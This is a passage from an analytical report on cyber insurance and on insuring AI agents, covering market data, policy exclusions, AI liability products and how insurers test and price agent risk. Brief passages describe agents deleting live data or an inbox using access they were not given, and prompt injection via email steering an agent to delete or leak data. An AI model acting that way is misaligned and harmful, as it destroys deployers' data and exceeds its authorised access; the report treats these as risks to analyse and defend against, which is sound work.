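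Insurers also need to know less to require a security control than to offer a fair discount for it. An insurer can require authentication if it is confident that nearly every customer is better off with it, without estimating how much it reduces each customer's losses, as it would have to do to set a discount. This may explain why insurers agreed on a short list of required precautions without ever learning to price security in detail. But a customer that has met the minimum still gains little by doing more.

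### The market in 2026

Prices have fallen since then. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) summarises the regulators' latest figures, which show that American prices fell for an eighth straight quarter in early 2026. The loss ratio rose to 53 percent in 2025, the highest since the ransomware surge.

| Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
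| US premiums, 2025 | $9.46 billion, up 3.5% | Hinton |
| US loss ratio, 2025 | 53%, up from 48.7% | Hinton |
| Worldwide premiums | About $16 billion | Trout and colleagues |
| Share of premiums passed to reinsurers | About 50% | Trout and colleagues |
| Share of an insured firm's loss covered in the average breach | 28% | Trout and colleagues |
| Share of all cyber losses insured | About 1% | Hinton |
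| | 1% to 10% | Trout and colleagues |

Part of the growth in American premiums came from one insurer, Beazley, moving business to the United States from an offshore company. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) cites the rating agency AM Best, which found premiums basically flat after adjusting for that move. Loss ratios also vary widely between insurers. Among the largest groups, Hinton lists Berkshire Hathaway at 88 percent and Beazley at 16 percent.

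Estimates of uninsured losses are much less reliable. Trout and colleagues put the world's total cyber losses in the tens of trillions of dollars. If insurers covered 1 percent of even $10 trillion, they would pay out $100 billion, far more than the $16 billion they collect in premiums. If they pay out roughly half of those premiums, a 1 percent share implies total losses of about $800 billion. The insured share is certainly small, but nobody appears to know total losses to within a factor of ten.

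The 28 percent figure matters for moral hazard because it means that even insured companies bear most of the cost of a breach. On the invented retailer's curve, a policy that covered 28 percent of the loss at a flat price would cut yearly spending on care from $69,300 to about $52,900 and raise the risk from 5 percent to 6.9 percent. That increase is noticeable, but far smaller than it would be under a policy that covered three quarters of the loss.

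Reinsurance weakens an insurer's incentive to check its customers' security. If a reinsurer takes half of the premiums and half of the claims, it also keeps half of the saving when claims fall. An insurer that spends a dollar on checking a customer's security, and so prevents two dollars of claims, then only breaks even. Reinsurers could make up for this by demanding stricter checks, but Trout and colleagues complain that reinsurers have tolerated lax ones.

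*Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* (Snape, 2026) warns that low prices may distract businesses that depend on outside technology from exclusions and reduced limits in their policies. The price cuts may now be over. *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P, which counts the quarters of decline differently from the regulators, thinks American prices could rise again in the second half of 2027. If insurers relax their security demands in the meantime to compete for customers, the minimum controls will have been a result of the hard market.

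### Comparing companies with and without cover

None of this establishes whether insured companies suffer more attacks or fewer. *MythBusters*, a short 2026 report by Marsh, addresses that question. Marsh is a large insurance broker, so it earns money when companies buy cyber cover. The report, produced with the University of St. Gallen's Institute of Insurance Economics, uses more than a decade of Marsh's records on clients with revenue under $1 billion.

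The researchers grouped companies whose ransomware attack rates had followed similar trends. In each group, some companies later bought cyber insurance and others never did. They lined up the buyers by year of purchase and compared their attack rates with those of the non-buyers, controlling for revenue, number of employees, industry, location and year. They found no evidence that buying insurance raised the risk of a ransomware attack.

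This design is better than simply comparing insured and uninsured companies, which may differ in many other ways. But Marsh gives no sample size. Attacks are rare, and by Woods's calculation a study of several thousand firms can miss even a large effect. Marsh's conclusion that cover "does not increase ransomware risk" is therefore stronger than its finding. The researchers also assumed that each client used only one broker, so a company that bought cover elsewhere would count as uninsured.

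Marsh subtitled the report "Purchasing Cyber Insurance Doesn't Change Your Risk of an Attack" and meant the result to reassure buyers that criminals do not single out insured companies. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that insurers make their customers safer. If insurers' demands had sharply improved security, the attack rate should have fallen after companies bought cover. A modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, especially because much of the data comes from years when insurers demanded little. The study also counted attacks without measuring how much damage they did.

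Oyima-Antseleve was more pessimistic, concluding that companies buy insurance in place of defences. The working paper covers non-financial companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed firms, in 2022 and 2023. It combines their financial accounts with security scores from SecurityScorecard, which rates firms by scanning their systems from outside. The odds of a breach were about 2.6 times as high for insured companies as for uninsured ones, after adjusting for size, debt and other characteristics.

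That estimate comes from 547 observations and is very imprecise, compatible with anything from almost no difference to more than six times the odds. It also cannot separate moral hazard from adverse selection. The paper treats a company as insured if its annual report mentions cyber insurance, but many insured companies may never mention it there.

The evidence that insurance replaces spending on defences is weaker still. Companies don't publish their security budgets, so Oyima-Antseleve used two broad accounting categories, overheads and research spending, as stand-ins. Among uninsured companies with low spending, those with worse security scores spent slightly more, which Oyima-Antseleve interprets as an effort to catch up. But the estimates for insured companies are almost the same. In the regression on overheads, the difference between the two groups' estimates is about a sixth of its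 standard error, so the data do not show that insured companies respond less to danger.

SecurityScorecard rates firms' security using outside scans, and its ratings are supposed to predict breaches. The paper repeats a claim that firms rated F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as firms rated A. Yet in the regression that linked insurance to breaches, the security score had no detectable relationship with breaches. The sample is too small to discredit such scans, but insurers who now rely on them should check that a score predicts claims before using it to set a price.

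Shauhin Talesh, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, used interviews, observation and insurance documents to study the advice and software that insurers bundle with their policies. He concluded in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* that these services are largely symbolic, reassuring customers and the public without making data much safer. This kind of research is good at explaining why companies accept a service that does little, but it cannot measure how many breaches the service prevents.

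### Better help after a breach

Insurers have a stronger record after something has gone wrong. Many policies give the customer quick access to investigators, lawyers and public relations firms. All the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed thought these services reduced losses. They were describing their own product, but they also had a motive to make it work, since their companies pay much of the cost of a badly handled breach.

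*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* explains the effect with a mathematical model. A firm first chooses how much to spend on preventing a breach and later, if one happens, how much to spend on limiting the damage. The insurer pays a share δ of the covered costs, which include all of the response spending but only a fraction β of the remaining loss. A dollar of response then costs the firm 1 − δ, while each dollar of loss avoided saves it 1 − δβ. The firm keeps spending until one more dollar of response prevents only

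(1 − δ) / (1 − δβ)

dollars of loss. Suppose the insurer pays 80 percent of covered costs and the policy covers half of the loss. A dollar of response costs the firm 20 cents, and a dollar of avoided loss saves it 60 cents. The firm will therefore pay for a response that prevents as little as 33 cents of damage per dollar, whereas an uninsured firm would stop once a dollar of response prevented less than a dollar of damage.

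In the same model, insurance usually reduces spending on prevention, as the care model predicts. With the right terms, the better response can outweigh this and lower the expected loss. In the example, the insurer and the firm together pay more for some of the extra response than it is worth to them. It may still be worthwhile if it protects people whose losses nobody compensates.

Capital One's 2019 data breach affected about 100 million people. The bank had $400 million of insurance cover with a $10 million deductible, and its insurers paid for much of the legal and customer support. But the bank caught the breach within 12 days, compared with an average of 297 in other incidents, because it was already running a scheme for outsiders to report security flaws as its own precaution.

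### When lawyers keep the findings off paper

During the response to a breach, a liability insurer's interests can also conflict with safety. Woods and Moore cite a study of 70 cyber claims in which lawyers' services were among the most common expenses. The insurer often chooses the lawyer, who commonly oversees the technical investigation.

The arrangement exists because of lawsuits. American courts generally let a company withhold material that its lawyers prepare for litigation. If the lawyer hires the investigators, that protection, called privilege, may extend to their findings. Privilege is more secure if few people see the findings, and most secure if nobody writes them down. A lawyer may therefore prefer a spoken briefing to a report that explains exactly which precaution was missing, because a customer suing over stolen data would want to use that report as evidence.

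Schwarcz and Wolff, who have also studied this practice with Daniel Woods, write that insurers do not always know which safeguards a company had in place when an attacker got in. Even their own claims records can lack this information, because the lawyers the insurers supplied did not want it recorded or shared. Without it, an insurer cannot tell whether authentication or better backups would have prevented more claims, or base its discounts on evidence. When the lawyers also keep the findings from the policyholder, its engineers have to repair a system without knowing exactly how it failed.

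An insurer that abandoned this practice would pay for any larger settlement itself, while other insurers and their customers would also benefit from what it learned. Laws that force disclosure change the incentives for every insurer at once. Trout argues that breach-notification laws have already done this to some extent, because companies that are less able to hide an incident have more reason to prevent one.

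### NotPetya and the meaning of war

In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Western governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion and the food company Mondelez claimed $100 million under their property insurance, which companies buy mainly against dangers such as fire. The insurers refused to pay, citing clauses that excluded acts of war.

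A court in New Jersey ruled for Merck. According to Oyima-Antseleve, the judge reasoned that there had been no declaration of war and no armed soldiers. The insurers had relied on an exclusion written with armies in mind, and nobody could be sure whether it covered malware until a court ruled. Woods and Moore note that researchers had already pointed out the ambiguity. Merck and its insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

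The disputes exposed a second problem, which the industry calls "silent cyber". Many property and liability policies neither included nor excluded losses from malware, so their insurers had never charged for the risk. Insurers have generally responded by excluding cyberattacks from those policies and selling separate cyber cover. This makes it clearer who pays, but can leave some of a customer's losses uninsured if the exclusion in one policy is broader than the cover in the other.

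Trout argues that insurers price large cyber risks fairly well, because the cyber loss ratio for 2017 was only 32.4 percent even though NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses. But the ratio was low partly because it excludes losses on property policies, and Merck's claim on its property policies alone came to nearly half of the $3 billion.

### Two readings of the record

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers did more to help customers limit their legal liability than to reduce their risk. In their account, insurers lacked data, could not assess customers properly and did not know which safeguards to require. Customers therefore saw little reward for better security, and lawyers often affected an insurer's costs more than engineers did. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers of AI agents to face the same problems.

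Trout, writing as an employee of AIUC, accepts much of this history but thinks it describes an immature market. Insurers eventually found precautions worth requiring, and they replaced some of the paperwork with continuous scanning. He also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable, which suggests that insurers price the risk correctly overall, even if they make mistakes with individual customers.

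The rate schedules and questionnaires are the best evidence for Schwarcz and Wolff's argument because they come from insurers' own files, but they are old. The policies that Romanosky's team studied date from 2007 to 2017, and Woods and Moore's interviews also took place before insurers tightened their demands. The evidence on lawyers depends less on when it was gathered, because an insurer with excellent scanning software can still prefer that nobody write down the cause of a breach.

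Trout's case rests on more recent changes, but nobody has shown how many breaches they prevented. His argument from profits doesn't show this either, because an insurer can keep its loss ratio at 50 percent while its customers suffer constant attacks, provided that it charges them enough. Trout himself says that good pricing overall is little evidence that insurers price each customer correctly, and any reward for taking care would have to come through the customer's own price.

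He also blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when companies hurriedly sent staff home and criminals took advantage. The pandemic plausibly explains part of the surge, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the jump in ransomware claims from 2019, before the lockdowns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with Trout as lead author, also blames the slow adoption of multi-factor authentication. If this ordinary login precaution could have reduced the losses, they were not simply bad luck.

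Recent claims figures are hard to interpret. Hinton quotes data from the insurer Chubb on customers with at least $1 billion in revenue. Their claims fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, which is consistent with the new controls working, but the average claim doubled to $4.4 million. As a result, the average claims cost per policy rose from roughly $330,000 to $440,000. Among Chubb's smaller customers, the average claim fell by about a third. Attackers, prices and the mix of customers all changed over the same period, so these figures don't isolate the effect of what insurers did.

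The Marsh study comes closest to the right comparison, and it found no change. A more useful study would compare breaches and losses at companies that adopted authentication because an insurer required it with those at similar companies that faced no such requirement. Insurers hold most of the records needed for this, except where their lawyers have prevented the records from being created.

Even an optimistic reading of the history includes a long delay, because insurers had sold cyber cover for about 20 years before they widely required a precaution that security specialists already recommended. Both sides want governments to make companies disclose more about incidents and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff add that federal reporting rules for attacks on critical infrastructure, which Congress passed in 2022, could have come two decades sooner if regulators had not assumed that insurers would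 gather the data.

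## What insurance for AI agents covers and excludes

Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion written for military action applied to malware. Deployers of AI agents could face similar disputes, because many policies were written before the agents existed.

An insurer deciding whether to pay for an AI agent's mistake first checks for an insured event, meaning an event of a kind the policy covers, such as a security failure or a negligent error in professional work. The trigger is what brings the cover into effect. In some liability policies it is an injury during the policy period, and in others it is a claim made during that period. Sellers of AI insurance use "trigger" more loosely for whatever the customer must show before the insurer pays, such as that the AI performed worse than intended. Conditions are the customer's duties, such as reporting a loss promptly.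 Exclusions remove some losses from cover, and limits cap what the insurer pays for the rest.

A policy may also have a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

How much the insurer pays also depends on how the policy defines a single loss. Suppose the retailer's agent repeats the same pricing error on ten nights, costing $80,000 each time, and the policy has the earlier $100,000 deductible and $750,000 limit. The insurer pays nothing if the errors count as ten losses, because each is smaller than the deductible, but pays $700,000 if they count as one loss of $800,000. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether there had been one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest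 that AI policies should specify when related errors count as one loss, for example whether mistakes caused by the same faulty data do.

### Policies that do not mention AI

Silent cover is cover for AI losses under an older policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI. Hopkins (2026) writes in *AI-related risks* that when today's policies cover AI, they usually do so silently rather than by design.

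Besides cyber insurance, several ordinary policies might pay. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers claims that a company did its work for clients negligently. General liability insurance covers injuries to outsiders, damage to their physical property and harms such as libel. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's managers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, told Leader's Edge (2025) that actual AI cases had affected eight different insurance policies.

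Which policy applies usually depends on the legal claim rather than the technology, according to the law firm Fenwick in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. If a company's hiring tool unfairly rejects applicants, they may claim discrimination, which falls under employment insurance. If staff paste confidential records into the same tool, the claim may fall under cyber or professional liability insurance. A company with several policies can therefore find that none covers a particular claim.

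An insurer that has not asked about agents cannot lower the premium of a customer who supervises them well, so *t* is zero for those precautions in the care model. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Because the surveys put different questions to different people, they are only weak evidence that underwriters are too relaxed.

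Insurers may already be paying AI claims under policies that don't mention AI. The chief executive of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, told S&P Global that traditional underwriters were paying claims while "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". Testudo benefits if companies distrust their old policies. Published claims figures are too sparse to check the remark, and *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes past claims data on autonomous systems as limited.

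### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. In January 2026 it made available three exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reproduces Verisk's descriptions of them.

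| Form | Where it applies | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, both main parts | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, second part only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

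Each insurer decides whether to add the forms to its policies. Their definition of generative AI, set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. Trout and colleagues call this definition workable for an exclusion, but object that it does not distinguish a chatbot that waits for the next question from an agent that acts for hours.

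Even this definition is open to dispute. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes a run of defective goods, causing thousands of identical claims. The manufacturer could argue that the camera generates nothing because it only judges whether each item is sound. The insurer could reply that a "pass" verdict is a response.

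The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. For example, if an agent postpones maintenance on a warehouse forklift that later injures a visitor, the insurer might refuse the claim even if a careless driver was also to blame.

However, the ISO forms change little for the retailer's deleted database, because standard general liability policies cover damage to tangible property and do not count electronic data as tangible. The retailer would probably have recovered nothing under its general liability policy in 2025 either.

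Some insurers have written their own broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley introduced one for several specialist kinds of liability insurance, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* calls the first "absolute" AI exclusion. According to Fenwick, absolute exclusions now appear in policies for directors, employment claims and the managers of pension plans, and purport to remove cover for claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI. A company could lose cover if shareholders sued because its managers had exaggerated what its AI could do.

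Other exclusions are poorly drafted. The Insurer (2025) found that an exclusion filed by Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool produces, and later withdrew the filing. American courts generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, so an unclear exclusion may protect the insurer less than intended, though a customer may have to sue to find out. Policyholder Pulse, a blog for insurance customers, says it is uncertain how courts will apply AI exclusions and that some could make a customer's cover illusory.

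### How far the exclusions have spread

Reports on the spread of exclusions appear to contradict one another. In August 2026, Reuters interviewed analysts and eight executives at major companies and found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions (Carrier Management, 2026). QBE's head of cyber said that losses from a conventional cyber incident remained covered even if AI was involved. But some executives said that parts of the industry were discussing targeted exclusions.

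In the same month, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, described an "AI exclusion boom" to Jergler. She had seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, and expected insurers to adopt them soon. An Australian trade report, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, said commercial insurers were moving from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability and E&O policies.

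Most of the disagreement arises because the sources discuss different types of policy. Reuters asked about cyber insurance, while McMullin and Lucas described other kinds of liability insurance. Fenwick calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks and finds the most significant new restrictions in insurance for managers. Cover also varies by country. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that affirms AI cover, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

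It remains uncertain how common AI exclusions are. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed. Approval allows an insurer to use a form, but the figure does not measure how many policies contain one. Counting forms would also miss what Fenwick calls "quiet" erosion, in which an insurer narrows a definition or interprets old wording more strictly without adding a labelled AI exclusion.

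Clarifying a policy can also narrow it. The broker Assured (2026) discusses a Financial Times report that QBE and Beazley were introducing sublimits in cyber policies for fines linked to AI misuse and for "LLMjacking", in which criminals run up bills on a company's AI account. Assured welcomes the change because existing policies do not expressly cover LLMjacking. The customer gets a smaller but more certain payment instead of a larger one that the insurer might have disputed. Whether the customer is better off depends on how likely the old policy was to pay.

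### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover explicitly insures AI losses. Some insurers add it to an existing policy. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC has added it to its intellectual property policy. Other insurers sell it as a separate policy. Start-ups design many of these policies but do not provide most of the capital. Armilla and Testudo, for example, are coverholders at Lloyd's, which means they can issue policies on behalf of the market's underwriters.

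| Seller | What leads to payment | Most it will pay | Whose capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | An AI system fails to perform as intended and causes liability | $25 million in total per company | Lloyd's underwriters including Chaucer, Axis and Convex |
| Testudo | Outsiders make claims over AI-generated outputs | $9.25 million per customer | Atrium, QBE and Apollo |
| AIUC | An AI agent causes losses | $50 million, according to AIUC | Insurers it described only as "the world's most trusted" |

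Armilla launched its policy in April 2025. According to the launch announcement, the policy covers legal costs and liabilities that result from an AI system's "underperformance", including critical errors and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). In January 2026 Armilla raised its limit to $25 million and advertised an "all risks" scope that includes autonomous agents (Armilla, 2026). An all-risks policy covers whatever it does not exclude, so its scope depends on the list of exclusions.

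A month later Armilla and the insurer Chaucer launched a pair of policies called Vanguard AI. Chaucer sells the cyber and technology E&O policy, which covers security breaches, system outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's policy covers liability from an agent's actions "where no cyber event has occurred". The two companies agreed in advance how to divide losses that involve both policies, which should spare the customer some disputes over which one applies.

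Testudo's policy is based on an AI system's outputs instead of its performance. Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE* describes it as covering third-party claims, including legal costs, where general liability policies may not apply. Atrium, which provides some of the capital, cites the spread of exclusions based on Verisk's wording as a reason to buy the policy. A libellous article written by a model is plainly an AI-generated output. A deletion command is also model-generated text, but a claims handler might not accept that the resulting damage arose from an "output" in the intended sense.

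AIUC's offer is harder to assess. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that it covers up to $50 million in losses. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced the first policy based on AIUC-1 certification and wrote that its agents could now be insured "just like any other employee". It did not disclose the insurer, the limit or the exclusions, so customers cannot tell from the announcement which of their own losses the policy would cover.

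Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells aiSure, which Reuters lists among policies for underperforming models, hallucinations and infringement of intellectual property. aiSure grew out of insuring performance guarantees. A vendor might promise that its model will make errors in no more than 2 percent of cases. If the model does worse, the insurer pays the agreed compensation. Such a promise is easy to check for a model that reads invoices, but much harder to write for an agent whose rare mistakes vary widely in cost.

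Smaller policies are also on sale, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurance Business's *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that monitors agents and blocks harmful actions, plans to back the remaining risk with its own money.

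Agent vendors are important customers for this insurance, though they may buy it for reasons that have little to do with safety. Armilla tells them that large companies now require AI insurance from their suppliers. But a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If a vendor's contract disclaims responsibility for deleted data, as Replit's terms do, a $25 million policy may pay the deployer nothing. If the vendor promises to indemnify the deployer, its ordinary E&O policy may exclude liabilities it took on by contract. Armilla advises vendors to ask their brokers about this exclusion.

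### The deleted database under four policies

The retailer's $1 million loss consists of $600,000 in its own losses and $400,000 in liability to customers. Suppose each policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $750,000 limit, and none has an AI exclusion or sublimit. The wordings below are typical, but real policies vary.

| Policy | What the retailer must show | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
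| Cyber, security events only | Someone gained unauthorised access | $0 | $1 million |
| Cyber, with cover for accidental system failures | The deletion caused a covered interruption | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Professional liability | Customers are suing over negligent professional services | $0 to $300,000 | $700,000 to $1 million |
| AI liability | The agent did not perform as intended, and the retailer is liable for the result | $300,000 | $700,000 |

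Cover for accidental system failures makes the biggest difference, and it predates AI agents. According to Morgan Lewis, Munich Re has observed that claims without a malicious act, such as those from human error or faulty software, are becoming more significant in cyber insurance. In the example, this cover pays for the retailer's lost sales and for rebuilding the data, but not for its liability to customers. An AI sublimit in the proportion Infosecurity Magazine describes would reduce the payment from $500,000 to $75,000.

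Professional liability insurance is a poor fit for the retailer because the retailer was maintaining its own servers, not performing a service for a client. It would suit PocketOS better because car-rental companies paid PocketOS to keep their bookings. A claim from them would look like an ordinary complaint about negligent technology services.

The AI policy has the most relevant trigger, but it covers only liability, so the retailer would still bear most of the loss. If the retailer also had the broader cyber policy, the two insurers would pay a total of $800,000, and the retailer would bear two deductibles. But either insurer could refuse to pay its share, the cyber insurer by blaming the agent's poor judgement and the AI insurer by classifying the deletion as a system outage.

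### Agents that act within their permissions

An AI agent can do the same damage as an intruder while using a valid password that the company gave it. The outcome of a cyber insurance claim then depends on details that may seem trivial to the company's engineers.

Suppose first that a criminal hides instructions in an email, and the retailer's agent reads them and deletes the database. This is called prompt injection. The agent used valid credentials, but the attacker acted maliciously, so the retailer has a good argument that a security failure occurred.

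The agent at PocketOS deleted live data using a valid token that it had found but had not been given for that job. No attacker was involved. PocketOS could compare the agent to an employee who opens a system without permission, which many cyber policies treat as unauthorised access. An insurer could reply that the agent is the company's own software and that the company left the token where it could read it.

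The retailer's position is worst if it gave the agent permission to delete databases and the agent used that permission unwisely, for instance by deleting the largest database when told to reduce storage costs. An executive at Verisk told Reuters that some insurers may treat it as a "non-cyber" event when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision. Even an AI policy that pays for underperformance could lead to a dispute, because the agent did reduce storage costs. The retailer would have to show that working "as intended" included keeping the shop running, even though it never said so.

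Morgan Lewis considers a different case, in which a company gives an agent access to its network to find and repair weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The company authorised the initial access, but the exposure of data is a familiar cyber loss. Policies that define the insured event by its result, such as a data breach or an interruption, are therefore more likely to cover losses caused by agents than policies that define it by how access was gained.

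Reed Smith's *Navigating cyber risk* notes that cyber policies often exclude fraud involving voluntary transfers and authorised access. If a fraudster tricks an AI agent into paying a false invoice, the insurer may argue that the company sent the money voluntarily, through software it had authorised to make payments.

Evidence may decide many of these disputes. Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals. Li, an actuary, is less confident in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that companies will have the evidence they need. Li describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the email inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and notes that it was not straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Trout and colleagues expect the same problem with exclusions for failures of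 a shared model, because without good logs it is often impossible to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in the deployer's setup.

Infosecurity Magazine points out that a cyber policy becomes less likely to pay as a company lets its AI do more without approval. Deployers who understood this would have a financial reason to keep a person in charge of destructive commands. But this incentive is an unintended result of old policy wording, and it applies equally to reckless agents and to well-designed ones with reliable backups.

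### What refusing cover does to care

An exclusion returns the loss to the deployer, which should restore some of the care that insurance discouraged. The effect depends on what the deployer believes about its policy. If *b* is the probability that it expects the insurer to pay, and the premium ignores its precautions, the condition from the care model becomes

−p′(x)L(1 − ab) = 1

The table applies this condition to the retailer's curve, assuming a policy that pays either 75 percent of the $1 million loss or nothing.

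| Retailer's situation | Yearly spending on care | Risk of loss | What it bears after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, and knows it | $0 | 20% | $250,000 |
| Unclear wording, expects even odds of payment | $45,800 | 8% | $250,000 or $1 million |
| Excluded, and knows it | $69,300 | 5% | $1 million |
| Excluded, but believes it has cover | $0 | 20% | $1 million |
| Excluded and knows it, with only $400,000 in assets | $23,500 | 12.5% | $400,000 |

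A retailer that has not noticed an exclusion takes as little care as if it were insured, but has no insurance when the loss comes. This is a realistic danger. Lucas reports that most clients have not checked their cover, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Old Policies for New Technology* that a business may discover a dispute over its cover only when it makes a claim. A plain warning at renewal would cost an insurer very little and could do more than the exclusion itself to make the retailer take care.

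In this model, unclear wording does better than generous cover because a retailer that doubts it will be paid still has something to lose. But that is a poor reason to leave policies vague, because a cautious company buys insurance to avoid uncertainty, and the money it and its insurer spend on a lawsuit over the wording does not prevent accidents.

When a firm cannot pay, other people bear part of an excluded loss. Under an exclusion, the retailer with $400,000 would take more care than under generous cover at a flat price, but after a deletion it could not pay its customers and other creditors in full. This matters most for the ISO exclusions, since general liability insurance pays mainly for harm to outsiders, such as a visitor injured by a forklift, who cannot read the company's policy or ask for a better one.

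Absolute exclusions also give managers a reason to use less AI, including low-risk tools, because they could lose their cover for a shareholder lawsuit if AI contributed to the claim in any way. Better supervision would make a claim less likely but would not restore the cover.

Large companies can also fill the gap with captives, as Fenwick suggests. A captive is an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. It can pay for AI losses that other insurers exclude, and because the money comes from the same corporate group, the group still has a reason to prevent those losses. A small firm such as PocketOS is unlikely to have the capital for one.

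Trout and colleagues regard exclusions as a healthy correction of mispriced risk, but object that an insurer that leaves the market learns nothing about preventing losses. They recommend affirmative cover, which AIUC sells. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, which also sells it, predicts that companies will try to buy back the cover that exclusions removed. Buying it back at a flat price would return the retailer to the first row of the table. The retailer would take more care only if the new insurer could tell a well-supervised agent from a dangerous one and charge accordingly.

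## How insurers measure, price and monitor an agent's risk

An insurer has to know which agents are well supervised before it can charge less for them. In the care model, *t* is the share of any saving in expected claims that the customer gets back as a lower premium. How large *t* can be for the retailer depends on what its insurer learns before the policy starts, how the insurer prices that information, and whether it notices when the agent changes. Trout and colleagues describe a method that covers all three steps. AIUC, which employs the lead author, sells the kind of audits and policies that the method requires.

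### The application and the tests

The retailer's application would begin with ordinary questions about its revenue and industry. Trout and colleagues would add questions about the agent, such as whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people supervise it. The answer about supervision may become less useful to an insurer over time. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports that the broker Lockton has warned that human safeguards lose effectiveness when agents transact on their own, which could change how insurers assess and price the agents' risk.

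Trout and colleagues expect that some of the most useful answers will be about the person in charge of AI risk. An insurer could ask that person to explain the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and either communicate with outsiders or make important changes inside the company. An agent that reads customers' emails and has access to private records should not also be able to send messages, because an attacker's email could then instruct it to leak the records.

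Insurance application forms can miss the most important detail. PocketOS could truthfully have answered that it kept backups, but the backups were lost along with the live data. An insurer would learn more from the log of a recent restore from backup.

Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test agents as well. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, allow rough comparisons between systems. Performance evaluations measure how often the customer's own agent fails at the jobs it will do. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to see how badly it can misbehave. Chaos testing introduces a fault, such as false data from one agent in a team, to see whether the other agents contain or spread it.

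AIUC already links tests to insurance. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, AIUC's certification process runs more than 5,000 simulated attacks based on documented failures. In ElevenLabs' announcement, AIUC's chief executive says insurers are confident enough in the process to offer cover to companies that pass. But a pass mark alone, like the minimum controls that cyber insurers require, gives a company little reason to do better.

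Even 5,000 tests reveal little about rare accidents. If an agent passes all of them, and they resemble its real work, an insurer can be 95 percent confident only that the agent fails less than about once in 1,700 attempts. A retailer's agent that makes 20,000 changes to live systems a year could still fail about 12 times a year. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 400,000 attempts would take 1.2 million tests without a failure. Results from simulated attacks are even harder to convert into a yearly failure rate, because testers choose attacks that are difficult rather than typical.

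Testers can estimate the rate of rare accidents by measuring each step towards them separately. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful deletion once in 2,000 changes, and the person who approves deletions misses one in 200 of the harmful ones. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in 400,000 changes, and a few thousand tests can measure each rate roughly. But the multiplication assumes that the two failures are unrelated, and a reviewer is most likely to miss harmful deletions that look sensible.

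### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for combining this information:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

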